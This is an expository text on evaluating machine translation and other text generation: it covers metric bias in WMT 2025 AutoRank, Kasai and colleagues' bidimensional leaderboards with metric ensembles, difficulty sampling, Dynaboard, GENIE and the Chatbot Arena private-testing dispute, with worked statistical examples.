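Careful researchers select with one metric and evaluate with others. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses CometKiwi only to choose candidates and scores the results with BLEU, MetricX, XCOMET and two other metrics. Pombal and colleagues' findings imply that XCOMET is a weak check on CometKiwi because the two metrics are related. The reranking study's human evaluation for English–Japanese is a stronger check.

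Some developers now make both the text generator and the metric that evaluates it. *Hy-MT3* (2026) presents a family of translation models and evaluates them with TransRubric, the developers' own metric. They tested TransRubric against ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English, and it ranked fourth among the eleven raters. This is good evidence that the metric is accurate in general, but a metric can agree well with people on average and still overrate one family of generators.

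### The two WMT rankings of 2025

WMT's preliminary ranking in August 2025 used only AutoRank, and the official ranking in November used human ratings. For most languages, AutoRank averaged scores from two LLM judges, the reference-based metrics MetricX and XCOMET, and the referenceless metric CometKiwi. Before averaging, the organizers put the scores on a common scale by subtracting the median system's score and dividing by the gap between the best system and the one at the 25th percentile. This kept a few very poor systems from shrinking the differences between the good ones. They then converted the average to a scale on which 1 is best.

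When the organizers published AutoRank, they warned that it might favor systems that used re-ranking. Eleven teams reported using MBR, and nine reported using quality estimation separately. The organizers had included LLM judges partly to reduce this bias, but some teams had already trained their systems to score well with the same kind of judge.

The best-known case is Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on rewards from a larger version of XCOMET and from an LLM judge that used the same method as the judge in AutoRank. It ranked first in AutoRank for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri, where the organizers used chrF++, a variant of chrF, instead of the five metrics. In the human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the winning group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT usually ranked lower.

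The table shows this and some other large moves. The official rank is given as a range when the ratings didn't separate neighboring systems, and it may count the human translation as an entry.

| Language pair | System | Use of metrics | Place by AutoRank | Official rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Training reward | 1 | 8–12 |
| English–Japanese | In2x | MBR | 2 | 9–16 |
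| English–Japanese | Mistral-Medium | Not reported | 10 | 2–5 |
| English–Italian | Laniqo | MBR and quality estimation | 10 | 17–18 |
| English–Chinese | Claude 4 | Not reported | 12 | 2–5 |
| English–Chinese | Algharb | MBR and quality estimation | 4 | 1 |

The first five rows fit the organizers' warning, but Algharb's doesn't. Its developers used both kinds of re-ranking, and people rated it even higher than AutoRank did. Shy-hunyuan-MT also did well by human standards, placing second for English–Czech and English–Russian and ranking as the best small open system for ten language pairs. Optimizing for metrics therefore seems to have improved some of these generators while making their automatic scores a poor measure of the improvement. The organizers say only that the training signal "may" explain the gap, since nobody has tested the same model without it.

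Comparing Command A, a general-purpose model, with CommandA-WMT, a version its developers tuned for translation with preference training and MBR, comes closer to such a test. For English–Czech, AutoRank ranked the tuned version higher, and so did the raters, by 82.6 to 76.4. For Egyptian Arabic, AutoRank again ranked the tuned version higher, but the raters gave it 34.6 and the original 74.0. A plausible explanation is that tuning for metric scores pushed the model towards Standard Arabic, which the trained metrics scored well. If so, optimization made the model worse at Egyptian Arabic because the metrics failed to penalize Standard Arabic.

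AutoRank also decided which systems people would rate. The organizers chose the eight best small open systems by AutoRank and then filled the remaining places with the next best systems of any kind. People didn't rate the other systems, about 20 per language pair, which kept their AutoRank position as their official result. If AutoRank had badly underrated one of them, nobody would have found out. For the next competition, WMT (2026) plans to have people rate all systems except obviously bad outliers.

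### Which of these problems a new metric can fix

Reference bias is the easiest to reduce. Leaderboard organizers can switch to a referenceless metric with a small machine bonus, such as COMET-QE, or keep their metric and commission better references. Developers can retrain a learned metric on ratings of recent outputs, which should help with unfamiliar text, but they will need new ratings each time the generators change. If the metric's input doesn't identify the dialect being scored, they also need to add that information.

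As generators get closer in quality, the scores of any noisy metric correlate less with quality, and a more accurate metric only postpones this. If the spread of quality falls from 10 points to 1, the noise has to fall from 3 points to 0.3 to keep the correlation at 0.96. A longer test reduces the noise that comes from which sentences happen to be in it, but not a metric's consistent bias toward one generator's style. Harder tests can widen the spread again, and WMT tried this in 2025 by selecting documents that a model predicted would be difficult to translate.

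Changing the metric is least reliable when developers have optimized a system for the old one. Tower-v2's developers had selected its WMT 2024 outputs with COMET, but switching to another metric brought no improvement. COMET's soft pairwise accuracy was 0.828, compared with 0.822 for MetricX and 0.820 for XCOMET.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which is trained to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores, using only systems not optimized for COMET. Its predictions then replace the suspect scores. In their main test, it left overall accuracy at 0.828 and raised accuracy against the three strongest rivals from 0.678 to 0.685. A version that used only reference-based metrics reached 0.851 overall. All these results concern a single optimized system.

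An unrelated metric that developers have never been able to run would be a better check until it is released. After that, they can use it for re-ranking and training too, so a leaderboard that publishes a new metric before each round also gives them a new target.

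## Bidimensional leaderboards: ranking by the metric that best matches people

The official leaderboard for MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, ranks entries by the word-matching metric CIDEr, which puts captions written by people in 250th place. Kasai's (2023) dissertation, *Towards Efficient, Customizable, and Communal Natural Language Processing*, reports that human captions came first when raters compared them with those of four strong captioning models on 500 photographs. For a photograph of a tennis player, all four models wrote that a man was holding a racket on a tennis court, while a person wrote that the player "shows controlled excitement while a crowd watches".

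The bidimensional leaderboard, or Billboard, is a design that lets a running leaderboard replace its automatic metric when a better one arrives. Kasai and colleagues posted it in December 2021 and presented it at the NAACL conference in July 2022.

Kasai and colleagues also wanted to bring together two groups of researchers who rarely use each other's work. The WMT metrics competition produces new metrics every year, but most translation teams never adopt them. Kasai and colleagues suggest that this is because WMT tests the new metrics only on that year's translation systems, and because a team that wants to use one has to install and run it itself, or even write the code.

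### How a Billboard ranks its entries

A Billboard accepts two kinds of entry for the same task and test set. A generator developer uploads a file of output text, and a metric developer uploads a program. To start a board, the organizers also need expert ratings for the outputs of some generators. The server then does the following:

1. It runs every metric on every output and averages each metric's scores for each generator.
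2. It computes the Pearson correlation between each metric's scores and the expert ratings, over all the single outputs that have ratings.
3. It takes the metric with the highest correlation and sorts the generators by their average score on it.

Visitors can still sort the table by any other metric. When someone submits a new generator, the server scores it with all the stored metric programs, so its developer doesn't have to install anything. When someone submits a new metric, the server runs it on all the stored outputs and repeats steps 2 and 3. A new metric can therefore change the order of generators already on the board.

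In an invented example, experts have rated three outputs from each of two generators, A and B. The leaderboard has one metric, and a developer submits a second.

| Output | Expert rating | Old metric | New metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sentence 1 | 90 | 46 | 65 |
| A, sentence 2 | 70 | 34 | 63 |
| A, sentence 3 | 80 | 42 | 62 |
| B, sentence 1 | 60 | 44 | 56 |
| B, sentence 2 | 50 | 32 | 54 |
| B, sentence 3 | 70 | 42 | 60 |

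The columns average 70, 40 and 60. Taking distances from these averages, as in the earlier example of Pearson's r, gives

$$r_{\text{old}} = \frac{260}{\sqrt{1000 \times 160}} = 0.65 \qquad r_{\text{new}} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{1000 \times 90}} \approx 0.93$$

The new metric wins, so the server now ranks by it. Suppose that the board also holds two more recent generators, C and D, which experts have not rated. These are the average scores of all four:

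| Generator | Rated by experts | Old metric | New metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | No | 43.0 | 66.0 |
| D | No | 41.0 | 68.0 |
| A | Yes | 40.7 | 63.3 |
| B | Yes | 39.3 | 56.7 |

D takes first place from C, although neither team has submitted anything new. No expert has read C's or D's output, so the change is right only if the new metric is as accurate on C and D as it was on A and B.

### Why the correlation uses single outputs

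Although the board ranks whole generators, Kasai and colleagues chose segment-level rather than system-level correlation to compare metrics, mainly because few generators have expert ratings. For Chinese–English translation, for example, the ratings covered ten entries, some of them human translations. Ten entries make 45 pairs, so Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs a metric orders correctly, can take only 46 values. With 15 metrics on the board, ties would be common. The image-caption ratings covered only four models and one set of human captions, far too few to compare metrics at the system level.

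They also wanted to avoid two familiar problems with system-level measures. Rank correlations penalize harmless swaps between generators of nearly equal quality, and a single outlier can dominate Pearson's r. Working at the segment level also has a practical use, because a metric that is accurate on single outputs can help organizers find human ratings that are likely to be wrong.

These are good reasons, but the rule has a weakness that Kasai and colleagues don't discuss. Some sentences are easier to translate than others, and a metric can earn a high correlation by recognizing the easy ones. Suppose that a rating is the sum of three independent parts: the generator's quality, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the ease of the sentence, with 10, and everything else, with 10. A useless metric that measures only the ease of the sentence would have a correlation of

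$$r = \frac{10}{\sqrt{2^2 + 10^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.70$$

This is higher than any correlation on the four boards that Kasai and colleagues released. Yet the metric would give every generator the same average score, because they all translate the same sentences. Real metrics also respond to the translation itself, so they can't be this bad, but the rule could still favor a metric that tracks sentence difficulty well over one that is better at comparing generators. Comparing only translations of the same sentence, as WMT can do in its segment-level tests, avoids this problem.

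The final version of the design shows each metric's system-level Kendall correlation next to the segment-level figure, so readers can see when the two disagree. Kasai and colleagues say that a later version could use another rule without changing how the rest of the design works.

Unless one metric is far ahead, which metric best matches people can depend heavily on how the organizers measure the match. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) ranks translation metrics by five measures of their worth. One version of COMET is 13th by Pearson correlation but second by the amount of human rating work it saves. Some metrics do well whichever measure is used, such as the largest CometKiwi model, which is first or second on all five.

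### Combining metrics

A metric that isn't very accurate by itself may still detect something that the others miss. The server therefore also builds an *ensemble metric*, which is a weighted sum of the metrics on the board. If $s_j$ is metric j's score for an output and $w_j$ is its weight, the ensemble's score is

$$\hat{h} = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

The server first puts all the metrics on the same scale by subtracting each metric's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then looks for weights that bring the ensemble's scores close to the expert ratings h, by minimizing

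$$\sum_{\text{rated outputs}} (h - \hat{h})^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term is ordinary least squares. The second, called an L1 penalty, keeps the weights small and sets many of them to exactly zero. If the metrics were uncorrelated, the penalty would lower every positive weight by the same amount, stopping at zero, so weights of 5, 3 and 1 might become 3, 1 and 0. When two metrics are near-duplicates, the server can shift weight from the worse one to the better one without increasing the penalty, so it tends to drop one of them.

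Kasai and colleagues raise λ until only three metrics remain. They could have reached a higher correlation by choosing λ for accuracy, but they preferred a formula that people can understand and that a team can compute without running 15 metrics.

The server compares the ensemble with the single metrics to choose which one ranks the generators. The ensemble has an unfair advantage because the server fits the ensemble's weights to the same human ratings it uses for this comparison. To remove this advantage, the server sets aside one generator's ratings, fits the weights on the rest, and uses them to score that generator. It repeats this for each rated generator, then computes one correlation between all the scores and the ratings. This imitates scoring a new generator that has no ratings.

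How much an ensemble can gain depends on how different its members are. Take two metrics on the same scale that each have a correlation of r with the experts and a correlation of ρ with each other. Their average has a correlation with the experts of

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

If two metrics each correlate with human judgments at r = 0.55 and with each other at ρ = 0.9, their average correlates with human judgments at only 0.56. If ρ is 0.6, the average reaches 0.61. A new metric whose mistakes differ from those of existing metrics can therefore improve the ensemble more than another good metric that resembles them. Kasai and colleagues hoped that the ensemble would encourage developers to build such metrics.

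### Signatures and stored outputs

The ensemble can change whenever someone submits a metric, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. Like SacreBLEU, the server handles this with signatures, one for each version of the ensemble. For example, `ensemble.wmt20-zh-en+refs.AB+version.1` identifies the Chinese–English board, its two human reference translations (A and B), and the version number. The server keeps the weights, the value of λ and the list of input metrics for each version.

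The server also keeps every generator's output so that it can rescore old entries. Anyone can download the outputs, so a researcher who distrusts the current metric can compare them another way.

The design assumes that a stored program will keep giving the same scores. This assumption is reasonable for BLEU, and for COMET if the leaderboard also stores the model and the software version. It is less safe for an LLM judge that runs on a company's servers, because the company can change or withdraw the model. The leaderboard could then still show the judge's old scores, but could not score new generators with the same judge.

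### Results on the first four boards

Kasai and colleagues released two leaderboards for translation, one for summarization and one for image captioning. They used expert ratings instead of crowdworker ratings, which they found less reliable. For translation, three professional translators had rated each sentence. For summarization, three experts had scored summaries of 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

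The table shows the boards as they stood on January 10, 2022. The last two columns give segment-level correlations with the expert ratings.

| Board | Generators | Metrics | Best single metric | Best single metric's correlation | Ensemble's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 19 | 15 | COMET | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| English–German | 17 | 11 | COMET | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| News summaries | 26 | 15 | COMET | 0.41 | 0.29 |
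| Image captions | 4 | 15 | RefCLIP-S | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The ensemble matched human ratings best on both translation boards, so it became the metric used to rank generators there. It was clearly better only for Chinese–English. Even there, its correlation of 0.61 means that it accounts for about 37% of the variation in the ratings (0.61² ≈ 0.37). For summaries, COMET accounts for about 17%.

These figures describe single outputs. Averaging over a whole test set removes much of the error, but the averages still can't reliably separate generators that are nearly tied. The top six Chinese–English generators scored between 78.74 and 78.85 on the ensemble, while the last of the 19 scored 73.89. The published ranking puts Huoshan Translate first by 0.04 points and gives no margin of error, and choosing the best available metric doesn't make such a small lead meaningful.

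COMET's first place for summaries was a surprise, because its developers had built it for translation. But its underlying language model handles many languages, so it can also compare an English summary with an English article. Summarization researchers had little reason to try this, since most used only ROUGE. The leaderboard runs all the metrics it can get, so it included COMET.

### Why the summarization ensemble failed

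The summarization ensemble's correlation of 0.29 with expert judgments looks odd given its formula, 2.85 × COMET + 0.26 × COMET-QE + 0.01 × BERTScore. As long as COMET and COMET-QE don't tend to disagree, this combination has a correlation above 0.99 with COMET alone, so its correlation with the expert judgments should be close to COMET's 0.41.

Kasai and colleagues traced most of the problem to one generator, a version of the language model GPT-2 that had not been trained on the usual collection of news summaries. Its output was very different from the others', and it had a disproportionate effect on the fitted weights. In the hold-out test, the server fits new weights for each generator it sets aside, then pools the scores from all these different formulas. The low figure of 0.29 therefore probably reflects unstable weights more than any flaw in the final formula. A single metric has no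 weights to fit, so it avoids this problem. When Kasai and colleagues removed the GPT-2 model, the ensemble beat COMET.

The explanation is convincing because they tested it, but the failure matters for a board meant to run by itself. They chose the segment level partly to limit the influence of outliers, yet one outlier still spoiled the ensemble, and a board that accepts entries from anyone will receive more outliers. The safeguard worked in this case because the ensemble lost to COMET and so wasn't used to rank the generators.

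### What each metric added to the ensembles

To see which members of an ensemble mattered, Kasai and colleagues removed one at a time and fitted new weights to the remaining metrics.

| Board | Full ensemble | Results after removing one member |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.61 | 0.57 without COMET-QE, 0.61 without COMET, 0.61 without BLEURT |
| English–German | 0.51 | 0.52 without any one of the three |
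| News summaries | 0.29 | 0.23 without COMET, 0.31 without either of the others |
| Image captions | 0.45 | 0.44 without RefCLIP-S, 0.42 without RefOnlyC, 0.43 without CIDEr |

For Chinese–English, the ensemble got worse only when COMET-QE was removed. COMET-QE is the only one of the three metrics that doesn't use references, and Kasai and colleagues conclude that it supplies information the other two lack. COMET and BLEURT both compare the output with human translations, so either can largely replace the other.

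The English–German board gives only weak evidence that combining metrics helps. Removing any one of the ensemble's three metrics slightly improved the correlation, which can happen because the server targets a set of three metrics rather than the highest correlation. The ensemble's lead over COMET was only 0.02, and its third metric, Prism-ref, had a weight of 0.02 against COMET's 1.19.

Kasai and colleagues take these results as a sign that current metrics are highly redundant. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2022) compares how metrics rank systems and reaches a similar conclusion, finding that automatic metrics are much more similar to each other than to human judgments. Adding another metric of the same kind would therefore help little, by the formula for averaging two metrics.

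### The number of references

The boards also helped reference-based metrics by giving them more human references than they usually have. The Chinese–English board has two human translations of each sentence, the English–German board has three, and the summarization board has ten human summaries of each article. BLEU can use several references directly. For metrics that accept only one, the server scores the output against each reference in turn and keeps the highest score, so an output needs to resemble only one reference to score well.

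Kasai and colleagues then repeated the comparison with fewer references. With only one reference, every reference-based metric correlated less with the experts than COMET-QE, which doesn't use references. This was true for both translation boards and for summarization. COMET was the best reference-based metric however many references it had, but it needed more than one to overtake COMET-QE. BLEU and ROUGE were far behind the newer metrics throughout.

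Most translation and summarization papers at the time used a reference-based metric with a single reference. On this evidence, the researchers could have measured quality more accurately without paying for a reference. The result also shows that a board's top metric depends on its test set as well as on the metrics. If the test sets had included only one reference translation of each sentence, COMET-QE would have been the best single metric on both translation boards.

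### Three copied sentences in first place

Lead-3, a rule that copies the first three sentences of the article, ranked first among the summarizers on the COMET-based leaderboard. T5 and BART, two large language models, came second and third. The human-written highlights published with the articles came tenth of 26.

Lead-3 is a strong baseline for news because journalists usually put the most important facts first. The board's rating scheme may help it further. Experts scored each summary for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and Kasai and colleagues averaged the four scores. Sentences copied from a competently written article are almost always fluent and consistent with it, so Lead-3 should do well on at least two of the four criteria, whether or not it chose the right facts. COMET also compares the summary with the article, and a copied sentence will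 be similar to its source.

COMET may have predicted the experts' average correctly, and that average may be a poor definition of a good summary, so the result doesn't show an error in COMET. Someone who wants a short text in new words would weight the four scores differently, which Kasai and colleagues allow for. But the Billboard's rule only selects the metric that best predicts the existing ratings, and doesn't test whether those ratings measure what readers want.

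### The expert ratings can go out of date

A Billboard updates its metrics when developers submit new ones, but nothing in the design updates the expert ratings. The ten rated Chinese–English entries all date from WMT 2020. For summaries, the ratings cover 18 of the 26 generators, counting the human highlights. If a much better generator were added to one of these boards today, the server would rank it with whichever metric best matched the expert ratings of those older outputs.

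The same drift that affects a fixed metric can therefore affect the choice of metric. The hold-out test for the ensemble shows how well it works on an entry from another team, but doesn't detect this drift because each generator that the server sets aside dates from the same period as the ones it keeps.

We can treat human captions as the output of a better generator to get an idea of what might happen as generators improve. Kasai computed the metrics' correlations with the raters' scores twice, once for the four captioning models alone and once with the human captions included. RefOnlyC is a version of RefCLIP-S that ignores the photograph.

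| Metric | Four models | Four models and human captions |
|---|---|---|
| RefCLIP-S | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| RefOnlyC | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| CIDEr | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| CLIP-S | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| BLEU | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Most of the correlations fell when the human captions were added. RefCLIP-S stayed first, so the board would have kept the right metric, but CLIP-S moved from slightly behind CIDEr to well ahead of it. If the human captions had been submitted as an ordinary entry without ratings, nobody would have noticed these changes, because the server would still have reported the figures in the first column. The margins of error are about 0.05 either way, so it isn't certain from the four models alone that RefCLIP-S was better than RefOnlyC.

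Because Kasai and colleagues took their ratings from earlier studies, a developer could also train a metric on the same ratings used to rank it. That metric would come first even if it judged new text poorly. The hold-out test protects only against an ensemble that overfits its weights, not against a submitted metric trained on the test ratings. The organizers could prevent this by collecting new ratings and keeping them secret until the metric is submitted.

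The obvious remedy is to collect new ratings regularly, starting with the generators at the top. Kasai and colleagues suggest that better crowdsourced rating methods could supply these ratings, but leave that to future work. Collecting them would bring back part of the cost that metrics are supposed to avoid, but a board might need to pay for ratings of only a few new generators per year and could score the other entries automatically.

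### What became of the boards

There is little sign that the boards grew. Their main results on January 10, 2022 were the same as on December 4, 2021, and Kasai's 2023 dissertation reprints the January table unchanged. The reprint is weak evidence of neglect, because a thesis chapter based on a paper would normally keep the paper's figures.

Kasai and colleagues filled the boards themselves with WMT 2020 submissions, summaries from an earlier study and the output of four captioning models. They also trained three fairly simple translation models to give groups without much computing power a comparable baseline. They invited others to submit through the project's website, but neither the paper nor the dissertation lists an entry from an outside team. They also hoped to build a "multidimensional" leaderboard that would track other properties, such as speed and robustness.

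It is unclear whether anyone else has run a leaderboard on this design. WMT's 2025 AutoRank also combined several metrics, but it averaged them instead of fitting their weights to human ratings. COMET has become much more common in translation papers since 2021, as Kasai and colleagues wanted, but researchers can run it without a Billboard, so its spread is not evidence of the design's influence.

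Kasai's 2023 dissertation still calls for evaluation that changes over time, but the next step it describes is a different project, RealTime QA, a benchmark that tests question-answering systems in real time instead of on a fixed set of questions.

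## Designs that renew the tests, reweight the scores or rank by human votes

A Billboard replaces the metric but keeps the test set and the expert ratings. In other designs, the organizers instead write new tests, let readers weight several scores for themselves, or ask people to judge every entry.

### A new test every year at WMT

WMT's translation competition has run yearly since 2006. The organizers collect fresh texts, teams submit translations within a few weeks, and people rate them. The metrics competition then reuses the same translations and ratings, so each year's metrics are tested on that year's systems. WMT therefore has a regular supply of ratings for new generators, which a Billboard lacks.

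The organizers decide what changes each year. For the 2025 test, Kocmi and colleagues used news articles from February of that year, posts on the social network Mastodon from March and April, and an amateur story published online in April. A model is less likely to have seen such recent texts in training. Teams also can't tune a system to a test that doesn't exist yet, although they can still tune it to a metric.

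Human rating is the main expense. Getting a language model to translate the 2025 test cost between 70 cents and 250 dollars, depending on the model. The raters made about 106,000 judgments for the 14 language pairs that used error span annotation. Multiplying each pair's count by its average time per judgment gives roughly 2,100 hours of work, from 48 hours for English–Ukrainian to 217 for English–Italian. These judgments cover only half of the test because, to save money, the organizers left out of the rating the passages that the systems had translated most alike, which would do little to show differences in quality between the systems.

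### Choosing difficult texts

A new test is of little use if every good system does well on it. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best English–Spanish translations were close to flawless. WMT's organizers responded in 2025 with *difficulty sampling*.

The organizers collected more text than they needed and ran a model called sentinel-src-25 on it. The model reads only the original-language paragraph and predicts how well systems will translate it. The organizers averaged the predictions over each document and kept the documents with the lowest predicted translation quality. They then read the selection and removed texts that were hard to translate because they were garbled. For the speech part of the test, the sampling discarded 90% of the video clips, and the manual check removed about two thirds of the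 rest.

Kocmi and colleagues didn't have enough literary text to sample from, so they included the stories unfiltered. In 11 of the 12 language pairs from English, the top system scored higher on the stories than on the news, social media or speech. For English–Estonian, it scored 96.8 on the stories and 71.0 on speech. This is what one would expect if the sampling worked, but the gap could have other causes. The speech texts contained transcription errors, and, as they point out, raters who look for errors may give high scores to literary translations that are correct but flat.

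Difficulty sampling also lets a learned model influence the ranking. If sentinel-src-25 fails to detect some kind of difficulty, such as irony, the test will contain too little of it for systems that handle it well to get credit.

### People rate every system in 2026

Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the 2026 competition would no longer use automatic scores to decide which systems people rate. WMT could still leave out the worst of the large or closed systems if there were too many entries. It also planned not to publish an automatic ranking beforehand.

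Rating twice as many systems equally thoroughly would cost about twice as much. WMT therefore planned to sample weaker systems "less and less" as the ratings came in.

The plan doesn't specify a rule for this, but *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Some WMT organizers co-wrote the paper.

Under one proposed rule, people first rate a few outputs from every system. After that, a system's chance of being rated next is proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With 19 systems, the leader gets about 28% of the new ratings, the runner-up 14% and the last system 1.5%. Compared with an even split, which would give each system 5.3%, this makes the top of the ranking more reliable and the bottom less reliable.

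Systems then have ratings on different texts, which can make a plain average unfair. Suppose system A scores 80 on an easy document and 60 on a hard one, while system B is rated only on the easy one and scores 75. B has the higher average, 75 to 70, although A beat it on the only document they share. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by treating each score as the sum of the system's quality, the document's ease and noise. A scored 20 points lower on the hard document, so the model predicts a score of 55 for B on it. This gives B a corrected average of 65, below A's 70.

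WMT also planned to show raters several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English–Japanese output from WMT 2025. With three translations on the screen, raters needed 53.7 seconds per passage instead of 77.8, or 31% less time. Two raters' scores for the same passage also differed by 17 points on average instead of 20. Adding a fourth translation brought no further gain. However, a translation scores slightly lower when a much better one is next to it.

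The organizers appear to have carried out the plan. The 2026 findings paper, which *Hy-MT3* cites, is subtitled *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

### GEM and its changing list of tasks

WMT covers only translation. Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues (2021), in *The GEM Benchmark*, proposed something similar for text generation more broadly, including summarization, simplification, dialogue and the description of data tables. They called GEM a "living" benchmark because they meant to keep changing its datasets, metrics and human evaluation methods. In their view, these have to improve together, since researchers learn little from a better model if they test it on an easy dataset or with a metric that is easy to game.

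GEM started with 11 datasets and had grown to 40, in 51 languages, by its second version in 2022. The organizers and the researchers who contribute datasets decide what to include. Adding a dataset takes them time because it needs documentation and often cleaning.

GEM reports many scores for each system, including measures of overlap with references, similarity of meaning and variety of wording, and doesn't merge them into one ranking. Readers learn more about a system this way than from BLEU alone. But they have to decide for themselves which system is best, and a team can advertise whichever score makes its own system look best.

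### Dynaboard lets the reader set the weights

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) produces a single ranking that each reader can change by choosing how much each measure counts. Developers upload their models, and the platform runs them all on the same hardware. It measures accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness to things like typing errors, and fairness, meaning whether an answer changes when someone swaps the names or gendered words in the input.

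The difficulty is that accuracy comes in percent and speed in examples per second. Dynaboard converts everything into points of accuracy, using an idea from economics, the rate at which people give up one good for another. It sorts the models by accuracy and, for each neighboring pair, divides the difference in speed by the difference in accuracy. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate. The combined score, called the Dynascore, is

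$$\text{Dynascore} = \sum_m w_m \, \frac{\text{value on measure } m}{\text{exchange rate of } m}$$

where the weights $w_m$ add up to 1, and accuracy has an exchange rate of 1.

In an invented example, a leaderboard scores models X, Y and Z on accuracy and speed. From X to Y, accuracy rises by 4 points and speed falls by 8, so the ratio of speed change to accuracy change is 2. From Y to Z, both change by 6, a ratio of 1. The exchange rate is the average of the two ratios, 1.5, so X's speed of 20 is worth 20/1.5 = 13.3 points of accuracy.

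| Model | Accuracy | Speed | Speed in accuracy points | Score with equal weights | Score with 75% on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 20 | 13.3 | 41.7 | 27.5 |
| Y | 74 | 12 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 24.5 |
| Z | 80 | 6 | 4.0 | 42.0 | 23.0 |

Z wins when all weights are equal and comes last when speed gets 75% of the weight. The design is meant to change the ranking this way, because someone who needs quick answers should see a different winner.

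A drawback of the exchange rate is that adding a model can change the order of the others. Suppose a fourth model is added with an accuracy of 81 and a speed of 1. It adds a ratio of 5, which raises the exchange rate to 2.67 and makes speed worth less. With equal weights, Y now scores 39.3 and X 38.8, so Y overtakes X although neither model has changed.

Weights matter a great deal when a system is good at one thing and bad at another. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 12 image generators separately for following the prompt, technical image quality and beauty. Z-Image-Turbo came first for technical quality and last for beauty, so its place in a combined ranking would depend almost entirely on the weights.

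Dynaboard's first tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, had correct answers. Translation has no single correct answer, so its accuracy score has to come from a metric. When WMT used the platform for a multilingual competition in 2021, that metric was a version of BLEU. Readers could change how much BLEU counted, but this would not make it measure translation quality any better.

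### Paying people to judge each entry

GENIE, which Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues introduced in 2021, works like an ordinary leaderboard for developers. They upload their system's output for translation, summarization, question answering or a commonsense reasoning task. The server then posts the output to a crowdsourcing site, where paid workers answer a fixed set of questions written by the organizers. The workers' answers decide the ranking and appear next to the usual automatic scores. Because the workers are paid for each evaluation, even a weak entry costs money.

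With a fixed budget, the organizers have to choose between many outputs with one judgment each and fewer outputs with several. Khashabi and colleagues favor single judgments, and a short calculation shows why. Let the quality of a system's outputs vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and let workers' scores for the same output also vary by 20. With n outputs and k judgments of each, the standard error of the system's average is

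$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{n} + \frac{20^2}{nk}}$$

With 600 judgments, rating 600 outputs once each gives an error of 1.15 points, and rating 200 outputs three times each gives 1.63. Repeated judgments reduce only the error from disagreement between raters, while new outputs also reduce the error from variation between outputs. WMT still had most passages rated twice in 2025, partly because repeated ratings are the only way to measure how much raters disagree.

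### Chatbot Arena and the Bradley–Terry model

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, in 2023. A visitor types any request, two anonymous language models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Visitors' requests and votes thus take the place of a test set and paid raters. Visitors are unpaid but get access to the models, which the operators and the model developers pay to run.

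No two models answer the same set of requests or face the same opponents, so the share of votes won would be misleading. A mediocre model could win most of its votes against weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a rating R and assumes that A beats B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A has a rating of 1300 and B has 1250, the exponent is −50/400 = −0.125. Ten to that power is 0.75, so the probability that A wins is 1/1.75, or 57%. Even with a 50-point gap, people prefer the lower-rated model's answer in 43 of 100 votes.

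A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A has won 60 of 100 votes against B, and B has won 60 of 100 against C. Each result gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which equals a gap of 70 points. A is then 140 points above C, which gives odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. The model therefore predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, although voters have never compared the two.

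This works only if a single number can describe a model's strength. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes, all three get the same rating, and the rating system wrongly predicts 50% for every match. A similar cycle could occur if one model is best at code, another at poetry and a third at short factual answers.

### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about two million votes and accused the Arena of favoring large companies. Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena.

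Their main complaint is about private testing. The Arena let some companies enter unreleased models under code names, look at the ratings and publish only the one they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. As with re-ranking, choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 27 equally good variants each have a rating error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. To show that such noise is real, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and their ratings differed by 17 points.

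Singh and colleagues also objected to the distribution of data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the votes and requests, while 83 models with public weights together accounted for about 30%. Such data can be valuable for training. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

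The operators replied that any developer could test privately and that they had published this policy a year earlier. They said testing variants helps companies release the one people like best, and that a public model's rating comes from fresh votes after its release, so any luck in its private score would not carry over. They also disputed the statistics on open models and noted that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge, so a gain there isn't a gain in human votes.

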